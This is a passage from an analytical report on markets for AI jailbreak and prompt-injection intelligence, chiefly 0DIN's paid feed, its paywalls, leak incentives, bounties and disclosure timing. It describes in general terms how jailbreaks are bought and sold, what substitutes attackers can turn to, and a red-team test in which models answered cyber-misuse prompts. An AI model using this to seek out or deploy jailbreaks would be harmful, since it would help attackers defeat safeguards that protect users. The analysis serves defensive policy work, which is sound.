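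In this example, stopping the leaks matters much more than choosing the right buyer. The leaking firm raises users' losses by 64 per cent, while the public buyer lowers them by about 1 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the cost of searching for flaws. In another case that Kannan and Telang plot, with $M$ at 6 and a top type of 10, the loss is 13.9 with no market, 19.0 with a leaking firm and 10.8, including bounties, with a public buyer. If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, a public buyer could do more good than the first example suggests.

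### What happened in the software market

In his doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, Ransbotham (2008) used two years of security alerts to test the worry about leaks. He compared flaws that finders had reported for money with flaws reported through unpaid channels. Attackers were just as likely to exploit the paid-for flaws, but less likely to do so in the first week after disclosure, and the paid-for flaws produced fewer alerts overall.

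The published version of the study is more favourable to the market. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, report that paid disclosure slowed the spread of attacks, reduced their number and lowered the risk of exploitation. The two accounts may not conflict, because the thesis analysed the risk of exploitation separately from whether attackers ever exploited a flaw.

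If intermediaries had been leaking the flaws they bought on a large scale, those flaws would probably have been attacked early. Ransbotham found the opposite, but the data can't exclude occasional leaks. Alerts mostly come from systems that recognise known attacks, and these systems could easily miss a leaked flaw that criminals used quietly before its disclosure. Part of the difference may also come from how the unpaid finders behaved. If some of them posted flaws publicly without warning the maker, paid disclosure would look better even if payment made no difference.

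Sutton and Nagle acknowledged the risk of a leak, which they expected to come from an employee or a customer. They described guarding against it with a confidentiality agreement backed by the threat of legal action. They also acknowledged that people who couldn't afford a subscription might wait months or years for a patch, but argued that paying customers usually had more valuable assets to protect. That argument fits the model's prediction that the firm serves the users with the most to lose.

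Sutton and Nagle also described three small firms, Immunity, GLEG and Argeniss, that sold subscribers working attacks on unpatched flaws and didn't tell the software's makers. This kept the information valuable for longer without anyone having to leak it. The firms sold the attacks for testing customers' own networks, though they noted that some customers might use them offensively. Withholding a flaw from the software's maker is much easier to get away with than leaking it, and seems a more realistic worry.

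A leak today would probably also do its damage sooner than when Ransbotham's data were collected. Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) followed a criminal exploit market from 2010 to 2017 and found that exploits were going on sale sooner after flaws were disclosed.

### Frightening people instead of leaking

A firm can also raise its income by making customers more afraid. Users decide whether to subscribe based on what they believe $S$ to be. If they believe it is twice its true value, the firm can double its fee and keep the same third of users. This causes no attacks, but customers overpay and may neglect more serious risks.

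Kannan and Telang mention a common belief in the security business that firms were "scaring" the market to sell their products. Sutton and Nagle describe a gentler version, in which a firm gets press coverage when a product's maker credits it with finding a flaw, which helps sales. They also say that "you could suffer a security breach if you don't buy" can be a compelling sales pitch for firms that don't tell the maker about flaws.

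AI intermediaries have the same incentive, and their customers have more trouble checking the claims because the industry has no agreed severity rating for jailbreaks. For example, 0DIN counted the old jailbreaks that worked on Claude Fable 5, but a bank couldn't use that count to judge how much harm they could do to its business.

Publicity can also push a slow provider to act and help customers who had underestimated the risk. Kannan and Telang note that keeping a flaw secret can be less responsible than disclosing it if criminals are already using it. Publicizing a jailbreak can easily leak it, though, because even a brief description can reveal how the attack works.

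### How well the assumptions fit AI

The biggest difference from ordinary software is that the provider of a hosted model can protect everyone at once. If it blocks a share $s$ of leaked attacks before anyone uses them, $S$ falls to $(1-s)R$ and the best bounty falls in proportion. The firm then buys fewer flaws and earns less on each, so its profit is roughly proportional to $(1-s)^2$. A provider that blocked 90 per cent of leaked attacks in time would reduce the profit from leaking by about 99 per cent. But providers can't reliably remove a jailbreak for good, and they can't act in time if the leak comes before the report. The incentive to leak is therefore weaker for hosted models only if the provider hears about the flaw early and acts quickly.

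Open-weight models push the result the other way. A leaked attack may keep working for years on copies the provider can't update, so companies that run those copies have a lasting reason to pay for detection signatures. This matters most for prompt injection against a company's own product, because a jailbreak gives attackers little when anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

The effect of competition is harder to judge. Kannan and Telang assume a single seller, on the grounds that a large firm can spread the cost of each bounty over more subscribers and drive out smaller ones. Rivals would lower fees and leave fewer users unprotected. In the worked example, halving the leaking firm's fee would raise the share of users who subscribe from 33 to 53 per cent. But the Delft researchers found that two competing threat feeds had very little in common, so each seller had a near-monopoly on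 its own findings. If AI feeds also overlap very little, a leak would hurt rivals' customers too and make the leaking firm's feed look better than its rivals' feeds.

Reputation should discourage leaking, although the model omits this effect. Users in the model know that the firm leaks, and they pay more because of it. In reality, finders would stop selling to such a firm, providers would stop talking to it, and customers might sue. The worked example suggests that these threats deter leaking most when a firm has other business to lose. If honest warnings earn almost nothing, a firm that sells only warnings has little future income to protect. Mozilla, unlike a small startup, has a browser and a well-known name at stake.

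Customers can also share what they buy. Kannan and Telang assume that they don't, but cite work by the economist Hal Varian suggesting that sharing may not matter. If three companies share one subscription, the seller can sell fewer subscriptions at a proportionately higher price, and the same users are left without warnings. This argument works for sharing among defenders, but a customer who passes a jailbreak to criminals creates the same danger as a leak by the seller. The seller may profit from such a leak without having done anything wrong, so it has less incentive to spend money on preventing one than the public would like.

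The model also assumes that the finder and the hacker are looking for the same flaw, which is often untrue of ordinary software. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND data in which the chance that two parties find the same flaw is under 1 per cent over ninety days and about 40 per cent over fourteen years. An early warning that lasts three or four months would therefore seldom prevent an attack unless someone had leaked the flaw. Jailbreaks probably overlap more, as 0DIN's rules for duplicate reports suggest. That helps honest sellers, because their warnings are more likely to cover something criminals will find for themselves.

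Finally, users in the economic model bear all the losses. When a jailbroken chatbot helps someone commit fraud, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the company running it, so the company may not pay much for a warning even if the attack is dangerous. This weakens the seller's incentive to leak, because the profit comes from frightened customers, but it also means that subscriptions will pay for too little defence. Prompt injection fits the economic model better because the company often loses its own data or money.

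### Other buyers

If the problem is a buyer that profits from other people's danger, the obvious alternative is one that loses money when attacks succeed. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) studies such a buyer, a software maker that pays bounties for flaws in its own product. The maker has no reason to leak those flaws, because it would lose money if attackers used them. In the paper's race model, which Oyama and colleagues extended, a bounty programme raises the maker's profit whenever it is workable, because limited bounties replace some unpredictable and much larger losses.

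The maker does have a reason to keep flaws secret, however, because bounty rules that stop finders from going public save it embarrassment. Secrecy can also leave users unaware that they are exposed. Gal-Or and colleagues don't count users' losses while they are unaware, and say they aren't proposing the best policy for society. They add that secrecy matters less if the maker can fix flaws almost instantly, which again favours hosted models.

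In their model, the best bounty rises with what a breach would cost the maker. This may help explain why AI providers pay for reports of hijacked agents and dangerous biology but rarely for ordinary jailbreaks, which cost them little. The best cash bounty also falls by half the value of the finder's gain in reputation, so a provider could save money by giving public credit. Kannan and Telang similarly suggest that a public body could offer recognition instead of cash.

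For invitation-only programmes, Gal-Or and colleagues calculate how many finders a maker should invite when it faces $m$ attackers:

$$n = \frac{\sqrt{9m^2-10m+1}-(m-1)}{4}$$

With ten attackers, the best number to invite is about five, and for larger groups it stays close to half. Inviting more people reduces each one's chance of winning, so they all search less hard. Nobody could count the potential attackers of a public chatbot, so the formula is little help in sizing a real programme. But it does give a reason besides secrecy for keeping a programme small.

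To improve on private buyers, Artes and Frei (2013) proposed an international programme to buy flaws and keep them from criminals, similar to Kannan and Telang's public buyer. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a market model built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, found that price alone doesn't control the market. It concluded that defenders could deplete attackers' stock of zero-days more efficiently by rewarding people who build tools for finding flaws. HackerOne earns its revenue from bounties, so this conclusion goes somewhat against its interest. For AI, this approach would mean paying for better probes as well as individual jailbreaks.

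In Kannan and Telang's model, a public buyer's free warning protects every user and gives the hacker no information. CERT could come close to this by waiting for a patch before it published. A public buyer of jailbreaks couldn't rely on waiting, because a jailbreak may never have a complete patch, and a warning detailed enough to help every defender would then also help attackers. The buyer could give the details to providers, much as Britain's AI Security Institute did through its 2025 contest with Gray Swan, and offer everyone else a hosted filter, which reveals less.

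## Do paywalls limit misuse or restrict defenders?

0DIN's free plan lets anyone see that a jailbreak exists and which models it affects, but only paying customers can read the prompt. This keeps the prompt from a fraudster who won't pay and from a student who maintains a free chatbot filter. Whether the paywall does more good than harm depends on the attack, especially on what a criminal could use instead.

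### What the free plan leaves out

0DIN says its free plan includes a dashboard, basic facts about each report and downloadable packs of probes. Prompts, leaked system prompts, bulk export and API access require a Team or Enterprise plan. 0DIN also publishes a weekly dataset that anyone can download and republish with credit. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) explains that most of the dataset's records contain only a summary, while a small set that 0DIN has approved contains the full attack.

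| Material | Public dataset | Free plan | Paid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, affected models, type of flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe packs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and replies | Approved set only | No | Yes |
| Variants for particular industries | Approved set only | No | Yes |
| Detection signatures | Approved set only | Apparently not | Yes |
| Leaked system prompts | No | No | Yes |

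The free probe packs partly undo the restriction on prompts. 0DIN says the packs cover jailbreaks it has "disclosed", but it uses that word for everything in its feed and lists each report's publication status separately, so some attacks in the packs may be unpublished. More likely, the packs lag behind the feed, and customers are paying for newer attacks, more detail and the convenience of having everything in one place.

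Detection signatures give an attacker less than probes do, yet the probes are free and access to signatures depends on the customer's plan. A firm that cared only about misuse would restrict the probes and give away the signatures. The arrangement makes more sense commercially, because a company that has just seen a free probe break its chatbot has a good reason to pay for the signature.

### What a buyer has to prove

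0DIN's published rules set no test for buyers, and companies request the feed by email. To process payments, 0DIN (2025) collects names, company names, addresses, phone numbers and payment details. It also estimates users' locations from their IP addresses, partly to prevent abuse. This information could help investigators trace a leak, but it doesn't show how a buyer intends to use the attacks.

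0DIN may vet buyers more thoroughly in private. A separate service agreement governs the feed, and staff can always turn down a buyer who seems suspicious. But 0DIN's published requirements are stricter for the finders it pays than for the buyers it supplies. A finder must show a government photo ID to collect $500 and must not be on a US sanctions list.

Vetting buyers by their intentions would be hard, because a penetration tester with a bank's permission and a thief would ask for the same product. To tell them apart, 0DIN would need something like a signed contract with the bank.

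Some people may get access without paying. At the feed's launch, Figueroa invited companies to email for a 30-day evaluation. In March 2026, 0DIN announced an invitation-only free trial of its managed scanner, including "pre-disclosure probes". Figueroa wrote in the launch post that scan results include a transcript of each exploit, so trial users could presumably read attacks that the public couldn't.

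Once a customer has access, 0DIN requires a second proof of identity at login and limits how fast software can pull data. These measures make a stolen password less useful, but they would not stop a trusted employee like Peter Williams from copying the whole catalogue.

### Who sees a flaw before a fix

Subscribers probably see many flaws before the provider has fixed them. 0DIN promised to put validated jailbreaks in the feed within hours, while the provider first gets an overview and must opt in to the full report. 0DIN's list of fields for the records customers export also includes separate dates for disclosure and publication, which suggests that customers see some reports before the public does.

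Subscribers' head start can last up to 120 days for a flaw in an application whose maker responds. If the maker doesn't respond to three contact attempts over two weeks, 0DIN publishes within another 30 days under its terms, which limits the head start to about six weeks. Flaws in models have no publication deadline, and 0DIN decides at its "sole discretion" when they have faded enough to publish.

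This rule prevents 0DIN from publishing a jailbreak that still works widely, but it also keeps the details from non-subscribers until those details are of little use to them. 0DIN has a financial interest in withholding attacks, since unpublished ones are a large part of what it sells, though there is no evidence that it has held one back for that reason.

Everyone else depends mainly on the provider. If it asks for the full report and improves its model or filters, all users of the hosted model benefit without paying 0DIN. If it ignores the email, only subscribers have the details. Companies running their own copy of an open-weight model may have to protect themselves either way.

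The filters promised in Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories* give customers a similar head start without handing them a working exploit. 0DIN's customers also get the prompt, which they need to test their own systems but not to block the attack.

### Price, identity checks, delay and redaction

Sellers have four main ways of restricting access, and each keeps out different people.

A price keeps out anyone who expects to gain less than the product costs. That includes bored teenagers and small-time fraudsters, but also small companies and most academics. It is least effective against the most serious attackers, because a gang that hopes to steal millions can afford a subscription. Sellers sometimes give security reasons for charging. The threat intelligence company Silent Push reserved some reports for its Enterprise customers because it considered the reports "too sensitive for the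 public sphere", according to its *Release 3.6 (January 2024)* (2024). Restricting a report to customers reduces the number of people who read it, but the ability to pay is little evidence that a customer is honest.

Identity checks keep out people who can't risk giving their names. An honest academic can complete them in perhaps an hour. A criminal with a real company or somebody else's passport can still get through, and so can an insider at a legitimate customer.

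Delayed publication limits a report to subscribers for a while, then opens it to everyone. The DFIR Report's *Threat Intelligence* offers clients more than 20 private briefs a year, usually soon after a break-in, while the public reports come later. A delay does the most good if a fix arrives before the public release. Without a fix, it postpones misuse and defence equally, and the seller benefits most.

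Redacting a prompt and leaving only a description stops people who lack the skill to reconstruct the attack, whatever their intentions. An expert criminal may need only a one-sentence summary, while a programmer at an ordinary company may not know how to test for the flaw.

In the neighbouring market for malware intelligence, OpenSourceMalware's *Pricing* puts the paywall in a different place, with a free feed that anyone can use to block confirmed malware. Paid plans start at $50,000 a year and add heavier automated use, reports awaiting confirmation and, at the top level, information about who is behind an attack. Free protection is easier to offer against malware than against jailbreaks, because a defender can block a known malicious file by its fingerprint without having a copy of it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a free hosted filter, with a charge for attack prompts and analysis.

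### A test for a single attack

Suppose a seller is deciding whether to restrict access to one attack or release it to everyone. The restriction does good by stopping attackers who have no other way to do the same harm:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{attackers who would use it} \times \text{share lacking a substitute} \times \text{share stopped} \times \text{harm each does}$$

It does harm by keeping the attack from defenders who needed it:

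$$\text{cost} = \text{excluded defenders} \times \text{share no fix protects} \times \text{loss each suffers}$$

The table applies this to two invented cases, a common jailbreak and a rare way past a safeguard against very serious harm. None of the numbers come from real attacks.

| | Common jailbreak | Rare bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who would use it | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share lacking a substitute | 5% | 90% |
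| Share stopped | 50% | 80% |
| Harm each does | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Benefit of restricting access | $25,000 | $14.4 million |
| Excluded defenders | 2,000 | 50 |
| Share no fix protects | 80% | 10% |
| Loss each suffers | $100 | $10,000 |
| Cost of restricting access | $160,000 | $50,000 |

Restricting the common jailbreak costs more than six times as much as it saves. It would break even only if 32 per cent of attackers had no substitute, rather than 5 per cent. Restricting the rare bypass is worthwhile even if it stops only one in 360 of the attackers who have no substitute.

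But the second case is a weak argument for selling subscriptions. A fifth of the attackers still get the attack, and those of them without a substitute do $3.6 million of harm. If a subscription saves each customer an average of $1,000 (a 10 per cent chance of losing $10,000), the seller needs more than 3,600 customers for the sale to do more good than harm. With 100 customers, it would be better to tell only the provider. This is roughly what happens when OpenAI buys a biology jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement.

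It also matters which restriction stops attackers. Suppose that in the common case, identity checks alone would stop 45 per cent of attackers, and adding a fee raises this to 50 per cent. The fee then prevents only $2,500 of additional harm, but it is the reason most of the excluded defenders lack access.

These calculations use averages, which can hide the risk of a leak. A restriction that "stops 80 per cent" of attackers might reliably stop four in five, or it might stop all of them unless somebody posts the file, with a one-in-five chance of that. The expected harm is the same, but in the second case it arrives all at once.

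### What attackers can use instead

An attacker who can't get a particular jailbreak can often find another. Promptfoo's free *Language Model Security Database* listed 985 research findings and 1,119 evaluated models in September 2026. The entries summarise published papers, so an attacker would still have to read the paper and get the method to work. The database shows how much has been public for years, but many of the tests are on old models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so it's unclear how many of these attacks would work on a current model.

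Attackers can also switch models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which the data and testing company Scale AI sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A reply counted as a violation if another language model classified it as offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model gave violating replies to 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed model did so for under 16 per cent, and the two best for under 1 per cent.

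The figure counts prompts, each sent as a single message, so it doesn't show that the other 56 per cent of attackers have no substitute. A real attacker can rephrase a request or retrain the model so that it stops refusing, and people without the skill to do either can rent a criminal service. On the other hand, the judge's verdict doesn't show that the code works, because a reply can be specific without being correct. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI labs and governments, so it benefits when the results look worrying, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap between open and closed models.

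An open-weight model is a good substitute for a closed model only if it is capable enough for the task. Someone who wants a convincing scam email doesn't need the best closed model, but someone who wants help breaking into a well-defended network may need it. Positive Technologies estimates that open-weight models are 5 to 13 months behind on hacking, so a jailbreak of a new closed model is probably most valuable to attackers in the first year. This supports temporary restrictions on jailbreaks that unlock unusual skills, but not restrictions on jailbreaks in general.

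Secrecy should prevent more harm with prompt injection than with jailbreaks, because a prompt injection attacker wants something from a particular victim. An uncensored model at home doesn't give the attacker access to the mailbox connected to a company's AI assistant, so the only substitute is another attack on the same assistant. The assistant's maker can often fix the flaw, and defenders then need the details less. Restricting access to the details until the flaw is fixed and then publishing them seems right, and 0DIN's disclosure deadlines for applications come fairly close to that.

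### Which defenders lose access

Nobody seems to have counted the defenders who can't afford AI attack intelligence feeds. There is good reason to think they include small companies, academics and free software maintainers, though each group loses something different.

A small company may have too little at stake to justify buying attack intelligence. If it expects to lose $1,000 a year to jailbreaks, it won't pay anything like the $30,000 or more that the Delft researchers found vendors charging for ordinary threat intelligence. Many such companies would gain little even from a free feed. They rent a hosted model, so they get the provider's fixes automatically, and they may have nobody who could install a signature. Even the security teams in the Delft interviews were short of analysts' time.

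For the common jailbreak in the table, if only 300 of the 2,000 excluded defenders would have used the information, the cost of restricting it falls from $160,000 to $24,000, slightly less than the benefit. The case for opening access therefore depends on whether defenders can act on what they get. A free filter that works as soon as someone switches it on would help far more small companies than a free collection of prompts.

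Paywalls keep academics from checking the sellers' claims unless they can get access through a customer, as the Delft intern did. 0DIN's weekly dataset helps researchers, but most of its records lack the prompt needed to reproduce the result. The approved records include the prompt, but 0DIN chose them, and they may not be typical of the collection.

Maintainers of free software can't include 0DIN's exported material in a public project even if they pay for it, because the licence forbids customers to redistribute it publicly. Microsoft's PyRIT deals with this by leaving the live attacks out. Its users can run the connector, but Thal explains that the prompts stay on 0DIN's side and each user needs a key. The maintainer of a free chatbot filter could perhaps train it on 0DIN's export, which includes a file designed for teaching models to refuse, but 0DIN's export page doesn't settle whether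 the maintainer could then give the trained filter away.

The number of organisations a paywall excludes can understate its effect on defenders. If 10,000 companies use a free filter whose maintainer is excluded, the maintainer counts as one excluded defender, but all 10,000 companies go without the protection the intelligence would have added.

0DIN offsets some of this. Its free scanner has "no paywalled features", according to 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner*, and in March 2026 it also offered free scan consultations and 19 "bonus 0-days" from its disclosure pipeline. Volunteers can use these offers but can't plan around them, because 0DIN decides what to release and when.

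### What happened when defenders shared for free

The largest test of free sharing came from conventional cybersecurity. In 2020, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. The coalition published a free blocklist of malicious web domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping hands* that it mostly collected what the security industry already had. Many domains submitted by volunteers never reached the list because they failed an automated check against VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security scanners.

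The check kept false alarms low but also changed the list's purpose. Only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of the domains were related to COVID-19, and the rest were mostly general abuse such as phishing, for which defences already existed. The coalition did better on COVID-19 domains, since existing abuse-detection systems had already identified only 25.1 per cent of them, compared with 58.4 per cent of the whole list. About 1 to 3 per cent of the list was therefore both related to COVID-19 and new.

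A similar group for jailbreaks could avoid part of this problem by running each submission on a model instead of checking whether existing detectors recognised it. New attacks would then have a better chance of being accepted. But anyone could use a public list of working jailbreaks, a danger the coalition largely avoided because a list of malicious domains is of little use to other criminals.

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, looked at free sharing over a longer period. They collected about 10 million records that organisations had shared publicly between 2014 and 2023 in a standard format called STIX. They found several weaknesses:

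- About 38 per cent of the records duplicated others from the same source.
- The sources together produced about 2,063 new records a day, against an estimated 450,000 new malware samples.
- Records tended to appear 2 to 12 days after news reports of an incident, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.
- At least one scanner on VirusTotal confirmed 78 per cent of the indicators they checked. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since a scanner can miss a new threat.

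The free sources listed domains and web addresses sooner than popular scanning services did, but files and server addresses later. Jin and colleagues conclude that the shared data is ineffective against very new malware. The same weakness would be serious for shared data on jailbreaks, where most of the value is in the first weeks.

The Delft study found similar gaps and delays in two expensive paid feeds, so none of this shows that paid feeds do better. Both kinds miss a lot, but outsiders can at least measure how much a free feed misses.

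### Sharing reports between AI developers

Organisations that receive a report of an AI flaw often don't share it with the other AI companies affected. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including 0DIN's. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients don't pass reports on by default. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from three companies therefore has to report it three times, on forms that ask for different things. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Researchers told the team they didn't know where to report such flaws, and many jailbreaks end up on social media.

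FLARE-AI is an attempt to fix this with a single form. The finder answers a few questions about the flaw, and the software produces a standard, machine-readable report that the finder can download or send to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. Longpre and colleagues designed it with comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only six fields are compulsory, so it should be quick to fill in.

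FLARE-AI warns the companies that can fix a flaw, but unlike a feed, it doesn't give a bank a detection signature. A finder who uses it to warn three providers may also lose 0DIN's bounty, because 0DIN wants unreported flaws. 0DIN could avoid this by paying for flaws that the finder had reported through FLARE-AI within, say, the past week.

Developers do share some attacks, as the sponsors of Gray Swan's 2025 contest did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. These exchanges reach the companies best able to use information about an attack, and they involve few enough people to keep it reasonably secret. They don't directly help companies that deploy the models, and outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

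### The sellers' best case

The sellers' best argument is that there would be less to share if nobody paid. In the test above, somebody has already found, checked and written up the attack. If free release meant that 0DIN could no longer afford to buy such attacks, the excluded defenders in the example would be no better off, and subscribers would lose their warning too. Providers would also stop getting 0DIN's free reports, which may be its most valuable service to people who never pay.

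Checking submissions costs money as well. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty* ranks its finders by "quality ratio", presumably the share of their submissions that 0DIN accepts. The leader has 75 per cent and the next four have 55 to 58 per cent. If so, 0DIN rejects almost half the submissions from some of its best finders, and its staff have to work out which ones to reject.

Bounties may cost less than the argument suggests. If 0DIN had paid $1,000, the top of its usual range for a jailbreak, for each of the 874 attacks it advertises, it would have spent $874,000. Nine customers paying $100,000 a year would cover that in one year. 0DIN's real prices are private, some flaws earn far more than $1,000, and salaries are an additional expense. Still, a feed with a few dozen large customers can probably pay for a lot of discovery. Earlier research on ordinary bounties also found that higher payments bring in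 few extra reports, so losing some revenue might not reduce discovery in proportion.

Most of 0DIN's large customers would probably keep paying if it released common jailbreaks from behind its paywall after a few months, because they pay for speed, convenience and support. 0DIN itself argues for wide distribution of its free scanner, saying that new attacks get caught faster as more developers use it. Academics and volunteers would rarely have bought a subscription, so 0DIN would lose few sales by giving them free access. The main cost would be checking who they are, which 0DIN already does for every finder it pays.
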